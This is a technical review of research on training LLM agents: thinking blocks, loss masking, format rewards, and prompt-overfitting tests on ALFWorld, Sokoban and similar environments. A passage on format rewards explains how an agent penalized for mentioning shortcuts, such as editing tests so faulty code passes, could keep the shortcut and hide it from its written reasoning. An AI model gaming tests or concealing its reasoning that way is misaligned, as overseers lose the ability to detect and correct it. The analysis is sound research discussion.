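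Liu and colleagues next replaced the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen trace that supported a different action. Later checkpoints more often stuck to the original prompt's action, particularly when the inserted trace was short. The researchers reasonably interpret this as growing reliance on the prompt, but a competent agent should also ignore reasoning that belongs to another situation. Swapping in a better plan for the same situation would have been a fairer test of whether reasoning can still change the action.

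They explain the pattern by how much of the training signal reaches the prompt. In the attention mechanism, which weights earlier tokens when the model produces the next one, part of the gradient follows

∂Lₜ/∂vᵢ = αₜ,ᵢ δₜ.

Here vᵢ is the information that token i passes forward, αₜ,ᵢ is the attention from action token t to token i, and δₜ is the error signal. Tokens that receive more attention also receive more of this signal. During action generation, nearly 80% of the attention went to the prompt, as did 73% to 85% of the measured gradient. Prompts are much longer than thoughts, which explains some of this. Still, on mathematics and science questions with short prompts, the two kinds of action did not converge during training.

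### Training less on the action

If the loss on actions strengthens the shortcut, reducing that loss should weaken it. Liu and colleagues left the action tokens out of the loss in a random 30% of the training examples and trained on the reasoning in those examples. They kept the loss on the action tag so that the model still learned when to stop thinking and act.

This improved results on out-of-domain tasks (types of task left out of training) in most combinations of model and environment. Here are the scores for Qwen3-8B with different shares of examples masked, in percent. The paper doesn't label them as in- or out-of-domain.

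| Examples with the action masked | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 25 | 58 |
| 10% | 61 | 26 | 61 |
| 30% | 63 | 27 | 62 |
| 50% | 61 | 24 | 59 |
| 70% | 60 | 27 | 61 |

With masking, reasoned actions generally led prompt actions by more in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but results on BFCL were mixed. Later checkpoints also stopped becoming more resistant to inserted reasoning, and both changes fit the explanation.

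In the table, however, masking just 10% of the actions produced most of the ALFWorld gain, even though the other 90% still rewarded the shortcut. This makes other explanations hard to rule out. Five epochs of training on the same actions might have been too many, in which case any reduction would help. A control that masked random tokens instead could have tested this.

The same masking also helped in reinforcement learning. Across two models and three environments, out-of-domain scores rose by two to eight points and in-domain scores by zero to four. The gap between the two shrank in four of the six cases, so masking seems to improve transfer to new tasks as well as general performance.

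None of this measures prompt overfitting as Aissi and colleagues defined it. Liu and colleagues count reliance on the latest observation as reliance on the prompt, though an agent needs that observation. They changed the tasks but kept the prompt layout and tags, so the gains might not hold if the prompt were reworded.

### Training only on the action

Sandha and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. They wanted to fix small errors in a model that already reasoned well, such as repeating a failed command or declaring a task finished too early. Their likelihood loss covers only the end of the reasoning block, the tool call and the end of the turn. A penalty holds the reasoning close to that of the original model. For each trajectory, they compute R, the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the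 thinking tokens, and add a multiple of

e^R − R − 1.

The penalty is zero when R is zero and grows as R moves away from zero in either direction. Because R is an average, changes to individual tokens can cancel out.

The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. The loss function does not account for all of the gain, because the method also simulates during training the rounding of weights done when a model is released. Most of the gain from an ordinary fine-tune with the same data and loss function disappeared after that rounding.

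A small model learning a text game may need to learn the reasoning, while a strong reasoning model may only need to improve how it acts. But if Liu and colleagues are right, training only on actions should strengthen the shortcut. Sandha and colleagues report that their model writes about as much reasoning per step as before, but that doesn't show how much the reasoning affects its actions.

### What the example runs have to contain

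The choice of trajectories can matter more than the choice of loss. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on simple synthetic tasks and tested them on real ones, including SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix reported bugs. In one training task, the agent finds a function from a description and writes a comment into the code. When they removed the editing commands and put the same text in the agent's final message instead, performance on 50 of the easier SWE-bench problems collapsed.

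They conclude that training must give the model practice in the output format of the target task. "Format" here means producing an edit to a file, which involves much more than the tags around it. A model trained without the editing commands had no practice with a tool it needed for every bug.

Xie and colleagues also found that successful trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini made the student model worse, because o3-mini often put its reasoning in one turn and its tool call in the next. After training, the student wrote turns that contained only thinking and never learned to call tools. Checking only whether the trajectories succeeded would not have revealed this problem. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it, the same data transferred well.

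Training in more varied environments also helps. A set of 500 trajectories worked better when it came from 500 code repositories than when it came from seven. Ishmam and Marino (2026) found in *TimeWarp* that text-based web agents became brittle after fine-tuning on a single version of a website. They recorded a teacher on several versions and trained on its thinking, planning and memory tokens as well as its actions. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7%, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of the extra versions.

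### Preparing the data

A good starting set has trajectories that use the same kinds of action as the real task, with each thought in the same turn as its action. For a current model, the closest equivalent of Agent-FLAN's conversational data is probably the model's own chat and tool-call format. A minority of examples can explicitly ask for other formats, and some should call for an ordinary reply without a tool. Masking observations is a sensible default, though there is little evidence for it, and it made no consistent difference in FireAct.

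If a small model needs to learn to reason, it makes sense to train it on both the thinking and action blocks, then try leaving the action out of the loss in 10% to 30% of examples. For a model that already reasons well, it is worth comparing the standard loss with training on its actions while holding its reasoning steady.

Two simple tests can catch problems before deployment. One is to force the model to act immediately, as Liu and colleagues did, and see how much the thinking block still adds. The other is to ask the model for a format that was not in the training data. If it keeps writing the old tags, it has overfit to the template, even if it scores well in the usual format.

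## Reinforcement learning with and without a thinking block

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens in a model's higher-scoring attempts more probable, but it provides no examples of what to write in the thinking block. Agents trained without a thinking block often learn the training task at least as well as agents trained with one, but in the broadest comparison so far they usually did worse in other environments.

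### How the template enters the reward

TGRL, the method behind the most ambitious claim for templates, has a simple reward. Chen and colleagues add two scores for each attempt:

R = R_outcome + R_format

The outcome score is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The format score is +1 for a valid tool-call format, 0 for minor problems and −1 for a completely invalid format.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one mathematics problem. Many training methods compare attempts at the same problem with each other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the studies below use, gives each attempt an advantage:

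A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

| Invented attempt | Outcome | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid format | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, invalid format | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, valid format | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, invalid format | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.41 |

Training makes the tokens in the first attempt more probable and the tokens in the last attempt less probable. The second attempt has no effect, even though its answer was right. Its advantage would be +1 if only the outcome counted. TGRL therefore gives the format as much weight as the answer.

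Other researchers use much smaller format scores, such as a penalty of 0.1. These can still have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four attempts all fail and one also breaks the format, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.1, and the badly formatted attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. If one of the other attempts instead succeeds and earns 10 points, the penalty barely matters, because the badly formatted attempt gets −0.59 and the other two failures get −0.57. A small penalty therefore affects formatting mainly when the attempts otherwise earn the same reward.

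A format reward also stops affecting training once the model always follows the format, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. In TGRL, the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 0.3 to 1.0 during training, while the average number of turns rose from 1.6 to 4. After that, the format reward would matter again only if the model made formatting errors.

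In the basic version of this training, every token the model generates in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent writes that the plate is in the fridge but then finds it on the table and finishes the task, training reinforces the false thought along with the successful commands. Training can also penalize a sensible thought if the parser misses the command after it, although such parsing failures made no detectable difference in Wang and Sang's programming runs.

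### TGRL without its template

Chen and colleagues trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with a Python interpreter. TGRL combines the reward, the XML template and an "answer" tool, which the model calls to finish and which requires the final answer in a box. The researchers removed each part in turn.

AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition. WebInstruct has questions from several subjects, including physics, biology, business and some mathematics. The scores are in percent.

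| Version | AIME 2024, 7B | AIME 2025, 7B | WebInstruct, 7B | AIME 2024, 32B | AIME 2025, 32B | WebInstruct, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TGRL | 50.5 | 36.7 | 73.6 | 71.3 | 56.7 | 82.3 |
| No answer tool | 39.7 | 25.6 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 43.4 | 72.1 |
| No two-part reward | 37.5 | 23.5 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 42.0 | 68.9 |
| No XML template | 37.5 | 26.3 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 44.9 | 70.5 |

This ablation is the closest to a direct test of whether a template helps an agent generalize. Without the template, the 7B model lost 13.0 points on AIME 2024 and 12.2 on WebInstruct, and the 32B model lost 10.5 and 11.8. The losses were about the same on both benchmarks, but removing the template should have hurt WebInstruct more if its main benefit were in new subjects. The template therefore raised performance on both without clearly narrowing the gap between mathematics and other subjects.

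A comparison with untrained models gives the claim more support. Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.4% on WebInstruct without training or tools. Training on mathematics raised this by 13.2 points with the template and by only 1.0 without it. On AIME 2024, where the untrained model scored 3.2%, most of the gain remained without the template. The template might therefore account for most of the improvement that carried over to other subjects.

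But removing the two-part reward also eliminated the WebInstruct gain, and removing the answer tool eliminated most of it, so the pattern isn't specific to the template. The untrained scores also come from an instruction-tuned model, while TGRL starts from a base model. Gains on an exam where the model began near zero are also hard to compare with gains on questions it already mostly answered correctly.

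Even on the kinder reading, the result concerns new subjects and not prompt overfitting, because the interface stayed the same at test time.

Chen and colleagues also don't say what replaced the template, so it is unclear which of the template's functions the ablated model lost, or whether the parser could still read the model's calls. On WebInstruct, the 7B version without the template did worse than three rival reinforcement-learning methods, which scored between 65.7% and 70.7%. Removing the template may have broken something that those methods handled in another way.

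The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent in places. For example, the two-part reward adds 10.2 points on WebInstruct according to the text, but 13.4 points at both model sizes based on the table.

### Thinking that fades during training

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) offers a cleaner comparison, training small agents based on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to play simple games with and without a thinking block. In the bandit game, the agent chooses between two options with different payoffs. The options were called "Teacher" and "Engineer" in training, and "Librarian" and "Trader" in the test. The engineer and the trader were the risky, high-paying choices, as their names might suggest. A harder version reversed these associations.

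In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Frozen Lake is another grid game, in which moves don't always go as intended. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | New names | 100.00 | 81.25 |
| Bandit | Reversed associations | 67.58 | 56.25 |
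| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.48 | 20.73 |
| Sokoban | Sokoban with new symbols | 18.75 | 26.17 |
| Sokoban | Larger Sokoban puzzles | 2.34 | 2.73 |
| Sokoban | Frozen Lake | 19.92 | 19.53 |

The agent clearly did better with thinking in the bandit game, where it makes one choice and the names are clues to the answer. But thinking did not reduce the drop in performance when the associations were reversed, which was 32 points with thinking and 25 without it.

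The Sokoban test with new symbols is close to a test of prompt overfitting, because it changes how the puzzle is written but not the puzzle itself. The agent without a thinking block scored 7.4 points higher. With 256 test puzzles per agent, that difference is only slightly larger than what could easily be due to chance, and another training run might not reproduce it. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a thinking block helps an agent handle a change of notation.

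The thinking agent also reasoned less as training went on. Its average Sokoban output shrank from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 training steps and 90 after 200. By then, the agent without a thinking block was writing 60 tokens, so thinking probably accounted for only about 30 of the 90. In the bandit game, output fell from 66 tokens to 18. The agent kept more of its reasoning with the reversed associations, where the obvious guess was wrong, and its output fell only from 69 tokens to 31.

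The reward came late and depended mainly on success, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it therefore couldn't distinguish coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error. Some agents wrote thoughts that didn't match the state of the game and still earned high rewards. The training included a penalty of 0.1 for outputs without valid thinking and answer tags, but an agent can avoid it by writing a short or false thought between the right tags.

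In longer training runs, the reasoning often became repetitive before performance collapsed, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap". In the bandit game, the agent considered various meanings for the names early on but later repeated the same phrases. A fixed format can't prevent this, because the text inside the thinking block can itself become a stock pattern.

Rewards often showed early signs of collapse. In one Frozen Lake run, the rewards for repeated attempts became much more alike at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Training only on the starting positions with the most varied rewards delayed or prevented the collapse.

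In Sokoban, the number of moves allowed per turn mattered more than the presence of a thinking block. The agent solved 13.67% of the puzzles with new symbols when limited to one move per turn, and 31.64% when allowed up to six. Comparisons of templates should therefore keep the number of actions per turn the same.

### Testing in other environments

A half-billion-parameter model may be too small to reason usefully about Sokoban. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from thinking with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (This group, mainly at Meta, is not the one that compared reasoned actions with prompt actions.) They trained an agent in one of ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and ScienceWorld and tested it in the others. For comparison, they turned thinking off in both training and testing.

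The table gives success rates in percent, first with thinking and then without it. The starting model had already had supervised fine-tuning on runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld.

| Trained on | Tested on ALFWorld | Tested on WebShop | Tested on Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 / 1.0 | 9.8 / 6.5 |
| WebShop | 17.0 / 4.5 | – | 9.0 / 12.5 |
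| Sokoban | 20.0 / 9.2 | 34.0 / 25.8 | – |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 / 6.2 | 35.8 / 32.5 | 12.0 / 14.0 |

Thinking helped in every test on ALFWorld and WebShop. It also helped on ScienceWorld, where the agent trained on WebShop scored 13.8% with thinking and 11.0% without, and the agent trained on Sokoban scored 13.0% and 7.8%. Sokoban was again the exception, as two of the three agents tested there did better without thinking.

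A second starting model, which had received only brief reinforcement learning on WebShop, gave more mixed results, with thinking helping in four of six tests. One of those runs is the best evidence that thinking can reduce overfitting to an environment. After training on ALFWorld, the agent without thinking succeeded in 77% of ALFWorld games and 0.8% of WebShop tasks, while the agent with thinking succeeded in 73% and 15.2%. The agent with thinking therefore had a smaller gap between the two environments, rather than just a higher success rate in both.

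Liu and colleagues argue that agents without thinking learn shortcuts that work only in the training environment, and that writing out the reasoning makes this less likely. This is plausible, but the experiment has only one starting score for each environment, so it is unclear how well the starting model would have done on WebShop without thinking. If it would have scored 1% anyway, training on ALFWorld did not make it worse. Testing each trained agent both with and without thinking would also have separated the effect of thinking during training from its effect at test time.

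Thinking reduced the losses in environments the agents hadn't trained on, but every agent in the table that used it still scored below the starting model there. Liu and colleagues describe some of the drops without thinking as larger than 200%. A success rate can't fall by more than 100%, so the raw scores are a better guide.

They had more success changing what the agent reads. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant details to the observations, such as a monitor in the ALFWorld house that displays a shopping page. With the fine-tuned starting model, this raised the WebShop-trained agent's score on ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the starting model's score. The ALFWorld-trained agent's score on WebShop didn't improve, but most combinations of starting model and environment gained overall. These agents already used a thinking block but still depended somewhat on familiar observations,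 and more varied training could reduce that dependence.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had a more selective effect on forgetting. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the model lost 11% of its WebShop score if it had been fine-tuned first and 56% if it hadn't. But the fine-tuned model forgot more on Sokoban, which wasn't in the fine-tuning data. Builders who add a fine-tuning stage should therefore include as many kinds of environment in the data as they can.

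### Acting before thinking

Thinking often helps agents elsewhere but doesn't reliably help in the training environment. In *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that this is because thinking makes agents try fewer actions. They compared agents with and without written reasoning on ALFWorld and WebShop. These are some of their success rates, in percent.

| Model | ALFWorld, with thinking | ALFWorld, without | WebShop, with thinking | WebShop, without |
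|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 45.0 | 22.7 | 31.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 39.7 | 19.9 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 63.8 | 46.4 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 72.9 |

Removing the thinking always hurt performance without reinforcement learning, but usually helped with it. Zhang and Zhang tested three reinforcement-learning methods on both model sizes and both environments, and the agent without thinking did better in nine of the twelve comparisons.

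Zhang and Zhang explain this with action entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next action. An agent that is equally likely to try four commands has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. If it first writes that it should go to the sink, it might then give that command a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, which lowers the entropy to about 0.17. An agent that almost always follows its first idea may never discover a better one. In ALFWorld, action entropy was generally lower after a thought, and Zhang and Zhang call this "Exploration Contraction".

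Low entropy after a thought doesn't prove that the agent explores less, however, because the variety may lie in the thoughts. For a single agent with observation o, thought t and action a,

H(a | o) = H(a | o, t) + I(a; t | o).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the action that remains after a particular thought. The second measures how much the choice of thought affects the action. An agent that writes a different plan on each attempt and follows it faithfully has a small first term but a large second one, so it still tries many actions. Zhang and Zhang argue that different thoughts tend to lead to the same actions, but counting the distinct actions across repeated attempts from the same state would have tested this more directly.

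Their remedy, Act-before-Reasoning (ActRe), has two stages. In the first, the agent writes its action and then a justification, and the software samples the most important words of the action more randomly. In the second, the agent reasons before acting, as usual. ActRe raised the success rate on ALFWorld from ordinary GRPO's 73% to 83% for the 1.5B model, and from 78% to 86% for the 7B model. The smaller model reached only 73% without the first stage and 78% without the second. It still reached 81% without the extra randomness, so most of the gain did not depend on that.

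An agent that acts before it reasons can't use that reasoning to choose the action, so ActRe uses this order only to gather more varied experience. The same limit applies when a JSON object puts the action field before the reasoning field.

But in Zhang and Zhang's own results, agents that never wrote thoughts reached 83.6% and 86.8% on ALFWorld with GRPO, about the same as ActRe's 83% and 86%. If only success in the training environment matters, leaving out the thinking block seems to work just as well and uses fewer tokens. Zhang and Zhang also say that keeping the reasoning improves generalization to unseen tasks, but they don't report a separate comparison on such tasks. The evidence for this claim comes mostly from Liu and colleagues.

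### Separate weights for thoughts and tool calls

Thinking and acting might also compete because training for both updates the same weights. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that answer questions with a search tool. Li, Yi and colleagues treated everything inside a search call as tool use and everything else the model wrote as reasoning. They could then train on only one type of token, much as developers mask parts of the loss in supervised fine-tuning.

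They compared the untrained model, a model trained only on tool-use tokens, one trained only on reasoning tokens, and one trained on both. Two further combinations completed their system of equations. Each model answered each question 50 times. They converted its share of right answers, s, to log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)). For the four main models, the equations reduce to this measure of interaction:

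λ = z_both − z_tool − z_reasoning + z_untrained

A negative λ means that training on both types of token produced a smaller gain than the sum of the gains from training on each type separately. Li and colleagues found mostly negative values and concluded that reasoning and tool use interfere with each other.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the sign alone. Suppose the untrained model gets a question right 20% of the time, each specialized model 50%, and the jointly trained model 70%. Then λ is about −0.54, even though joint training gave the best result. The two kinds of training may have fixed some of the same mistakes. The most negative values occurred on questions that each specialized model could already answer well, where such overlap seems most likely.

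The other diagnostic result is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues measured the gradients, the directions in which training would change the weights. Gradients from the same type of token pointed in similar directions, but those from reasoning and tool-use tokens were nearly at right angles. The two skills therefore require different changes to the weights, but those changes don't necessarily conflict. To a first approximation, a small step that improves one skill leaves the other unchanged.

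The training results are better evidence for separating reasoning from tool use. In Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning (DART), Li and colleagues froze the original model and added two small sets of trainable weights, one for reasoning tokens and one for tool-use tokens. The model switches from the reasoning weights to the tool-use weights at the tag that opens a search call.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 39.9% across seven question-answering datasets when trained with DART, and 33.6% with Search-R1, a standard method that trains all the weights on both types of token. A single set of added weights with the same total capacity as DART's did about as well as Search-R1, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. Two separate models did about as well as DART. When DART and Search-R1 received the same search results, DART still gave more right answers, which suggests that its reasoning had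 improved as well as its searches.

The gain was similar on familiar and unfamiliar data, averaging 5.8 points on the two datasets used in training and 6.5 on the other five. DART therefore improved the agent's overall performance more than its ability to handle unfamiliar data. Its training software also needs the template's tags to distinguish reasoning tokens from tool-call tokens.

### What the format reward should check

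A format reward isn't always necessary. In *Temp-R1*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about dated facts. They first taught it the tags through supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's trajectories, then rewarded only correct answers. This reward still indirectly encouraged the agent to keep the format, because the software had to extract the answer.

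Besides a general thinking block, Gong and colleagues' template has separate tags for planning, filtering facts and putting them in order. Removing these separate tags lowered the score from 78.0% to 62.0%. Skipping the supervised stage lowered it to 58.2%. The separate tags also tell the agent which steps to take, so the drop to 62.0% may reflect the loss of those instructions as much as the loss of the tags themselves.

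Where a format reward is useful, it should check that the thinking block is present, that it closes properly, and that a readable action follows it. Software can check this without judging the reasoning, so an empty or false thought can pass, as in RAGEN. Wang and colleagues therefore call for finer rewards that take the reasoning into account.

Rewarding or penalizing what the model writes in the block is risky, though. Suppose a coding agent loses points whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. The agent can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Either way, the reasoning will look better to someone who reads only that, but in the second case the agent still takes the shortcut, and it is harder to detect.

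Developers can discourage shortcuts by checking what the agent does. In ALFWorld, the software can check whether the plate went into the sink, regardless of what the agent wrote. It can also give partial credit for washing the plate, which provides an earlier signal without grading the thought. This avoids directly rewarding the agent for a thought that sounds good, but the reward can still affect the reasoning because the thinking tokens usually share the reward for the actions.

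For most agents, it makes sense to teach the template in a short supervised stage and then apply a small penalty for missing or badly ordered blocks. During training, the builder should log the length of thoughts, the variety of actions taken from the same state, and the spread of rewards across attempts. Shrinking thoughts aren't a problem if the task is easy, but a sudden drop in the variety of actions may be an early sign of collapse.

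It is also worth training a second agent without a thinking block, with a parser that can read its actions and the same limit on actions per turn. The builder should test both agents, each with thinking on and off, in the training environment and at least one other. If the agent trained without thinking does as well everywhere, the thinking block probably isn't worth its tokens.

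## Testing for overfitting to the wording and layout of the prompt

Moving an agent to a new environment changes the task, the rules and the prompt at once. To test whether an agent depends on the wording and layout of its prompt, we have to keep the task the same and change only how the prompt presents it. Small agents trained with reinforcement learning have lost 30 points or more in such tests. But the agents in the study that named the problem wrote no reasoning, so its results can't show whether a think-and-act template helps.

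### Formatting sensitivity in ordinary models

Researchers had found that language models are sensitive to prompt formatting before anyone measured this in trained agents. The usual reference is a 2023 paper by Sclar and colleagues, who varied only superficial features of a prompt, such as separators, capitalization and spacing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarizes their results: accuracy differed between formats by up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B and up to 56 for GPT-3.5. The median spread for GPT-3.5, over 53 tasks and 320 formats, was only 6.4 points. The median is a better guide to what a builder should expect, because the maximum is the worst case among many combinations.

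Results on later models are mixed. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. But *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring rules that miss valid answers. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores varied little between prompts and average accuracy rose. In *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 outputs from four models, much of the difference in accuracy also depended on whether the software could parse the answer. Sensitivity differed sharply between the models.

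An agent still fails its task if the parser can't read its action, so this sensitivity matters in deployment, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the prompt.

Models still seem somewhat sensitive to prompt wording when they use tools. *MemToC* (2026) measures how often a model keeps its own answer when a tool contradicts it. Within a single model, that rate varied by 7 to 15 points across three formulations of the same questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked highest on one formulation and lowest on another. Deleting a sentence stating that the tool could not be called again made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow a correct tool 9.3 points less often, although the sentence was not about whether to trust the tool. *AgentPerturb* (2026) also reports consistent losses when agents' inputs change, and in 30 failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash the agent rarely questioned the altered input.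 However, some of those changes corrupt the information, so they test more than wording.

### A definition of prompt overfitting

Aissi and colleagues treat a prompt formulation P as a function that turns an observation and a goal into a prompt. Let J(π, P) be agent π's expected reward when its prompts come from P. A formulation preserves information if, for every goal, the best possible agent reading its prompts could get as much reward as the best possible agent reading the original observation and goal.

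An agent trained on formulation Pᵢ overfits to its prompt if there is another information-preserving formulation Pⱼ for which

J(π, Pᵢ) is significantly higher than J(π, Pⱼ).

One bad formulation is enough to meet this definition, so a tester who tries fifty formulations is more likely to find overfitting than one who tries three. Comparing two agents therefore requires testing both on the same set.

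The definition also leaves out how the model behaved before training. Suppose a model scores 40% on Pᵢ and 30% on Pⱼ before training, and 90% and 60% after. The gap grows from 10 points to 30. The original 10 points may exist because Pⱼ is harder for the model to interpret, and only the other 20 are plausibly an effect of training. Anyone who attributes the gap to training should report its size before and after.

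### Agents trained on one prompt

The experiments used two text environments. BabyAI-Text is a grid world with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and the prompt describes what is nearby in sentences like "You see a grey key 2 steps right". TWC-Medium is a household game in which the agent needs some common sense to put two or three misplaced objects where they belong. The prompt lists the possible actions in both environments.

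Here are shortened, invented versions of three of the four formulations. The basic one uses line breaks:

```
Possible actions: close fridge, take mug from table
Goal: clean the kitchen
Observation: You see a fridge. A mug is on the table.
Inventory: nothing
Next action:
```

The tagged one, with square brackets in place of angle brackets:

```
[Begin Goal] clean the kitchen [End Goal]
[Begin Inventory] nothing [End Inventory]
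```

And the paraphrase:

```
You find yourself in a messy house. You can close the
fridge or take the mug from the table. Your goal is to
clean the kitchen. Your next action is to
```

The fourth reorders the parts of the basic one.

The agents did not write their actions freely. For each listed action a, the software computed the probability that the model would write it after prompt p, corrected for its length |a| in tokens, and divided by the total for all the actions:

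π(a | p) = P(a | p)^(1/|a|) / Σ_b P(b | p)^(1/|b|)

The agent therefore always chose a valid action. Its commands couldn't be lost in parsing, so the objection that prompt sensitivity is an artifact of answer extraction doesn't apply here.

Aissi and colleagues trained the agents with a reinforcement-learning method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for 500,000 steps, using five random seeds. They mainly tested Flan-T5 models with 78 million and 780 million parameters and a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion. After training on the basic formulation, both Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of household games with that prompt, up from at most 45%. On the paraphrase, success fell by over 30 percentage points in the worst case. In BabyAI-Text, the tagged version, rather than the paraphrase, led to a drop of over 30 points.

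The household paraphrase gives the agent an extra hint that many things are out of place and need putting away, so missing information can't explain the loss.

Two larger models, tested only in the household game, also did best on the prompt they had trained on.

| Trained on the basic formulation | Basic | Reordered | Tagged | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7B (success, %) | 93 | 89 | 84 | 74 |
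| LLaMA, 7B (success, %) | 90 | 72 | 75 | 79 |

LLaMA did worst on the prompt with the same sections in a different order, and Flan-T5 did worst on the paraphrased prompt. A test with only one alternative prompt would have ranked these two models differently depending on which prompt it used.

Some failures were only partial. In one example, the 780-million-parameter agent reading the tagged prompt alternated between two actions four times before finishing the task. Success rates alone don't show this, so a tester should also count steps.

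### What happens inside the model

Aissi and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a prompt. They compared representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They averaged the similarity between different game states written in the same formulation, and separately between two formulations of the same state.

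| Model and training | Different states, same format | Same state, different formats |
|---|---|---|
| 78M, untrained | 0.992 | 0.376 |
| 78M, one formulation | 0.991 | 0.382 |
| 78M, all four formulations | 0.991 | 0.371 |
| 78M, contrastive loss | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| 1.3B, untrained | 0.995 | 0.552 |
| 1.3B, one formulation | 0.994 | 0.539 |
| 1.3B, all four formulations | 0.997 | 0.501 |
| 1.3B, contrastive loss | 0.994 | 0.940 |

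The model therefore represents a kitchen with a mug on the table almost the same way as a kitchen with the mug put away, provided the two prompts share a layout. It represents the same kitchen quite differently when the prompt layout changes. Aissi and colleagues conclude that the models capture more about a prompt's formulation than about its content, and they take this as evidence of prompt overfitting.

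The results support that account less than they first appear to. The models grouped prompts by format before any training, and training on one formulation hardly changed this. The grouping may therefore explain why a new layout can confuse an agent, but the agent didn't learn it from its training prompt. A similarity of 0.99 also clearly leaves enough difference for the agent to use the state, since it wins 90% of its games.

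Training on all four formulations made the agents more consistent across prompts but did not make their representations of the formulations more similar. An agent can apparently learn to act correctly in several formats while still representing each one separately.

### A loss that brings the formats together

The contrastive loss directly discourages the model from grouping states by formulation. It takes one state written in two formulations and a different state written in the first. It penalizes the model unless the two versions of the same state are closer together, by a set margin, than the two different states written in the same formulation.

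Let z be the model's representation of a prompt, x a state with its goal, x′ another state with its goal, and Δ the squared distance between two representations. For formulations i and j, the loss is the average of

max(Δ(zᵢ(x), zⱼ(x)) − Δ(zᵢ(x), zᵢ(x′)) + 1, 0).

Suppose the two versions of one kitchen are at a distance of 4, and two different kitchens in the same layout are at a distance of 1. The loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. If training changes the distances to 1 and 3, the loss is zero, because 1 − 3 + 1 is negative. The full training objective averages this loss over all pairs of formulations, multiplies it by 0.5, and adds it to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss.

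Aissi and colleagues had one agent play using only the basic prompt formulation, and used the other three formulations just for the contrastive loss. They compared it with a second agent that played using all four. They then gave both agents a new formulation, with the sections renamed and reordered.

| Success on the new formulation (%) | Played with all four | Played with one, plus contrastive loss |
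|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78M | 77 ± 11 | 92 ± 2 |
| Flan-T5, 780M | 80 ± 6 | 86 ± 5 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 66 ± 2 | 76 ± 3 |

The contrastive agent did better at every size, though the ranges overlap for the 780-million-parameter model. Its training had also included all four layouts, so the result doesn't show that training on one is enough. The new prompt is only partly new, because it opens with the same passage about a messy house as the paraphrase. The paper also gives no score on this prompt for an agent trained in the ordinary way on one formulation, which would be the most useful baseline.

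In BabyAI-Text, the contrastive loss's advantage over training on all four original prompt formulations disappeared for one model, a 780-million-parameter agent. Averaged over those formulations, the agent succeeded in 63% of tasks after ordinary training on one formulation, 85% after training on all four, and 82% with the contrastive loss.

The results depended heavily on which tokens the loss was applied to. Success rates on the four formulations were between 91% and 97% when it was applied to the first token of the prompt, and between 66% and 85% when it was applied to the average of all the tokens.

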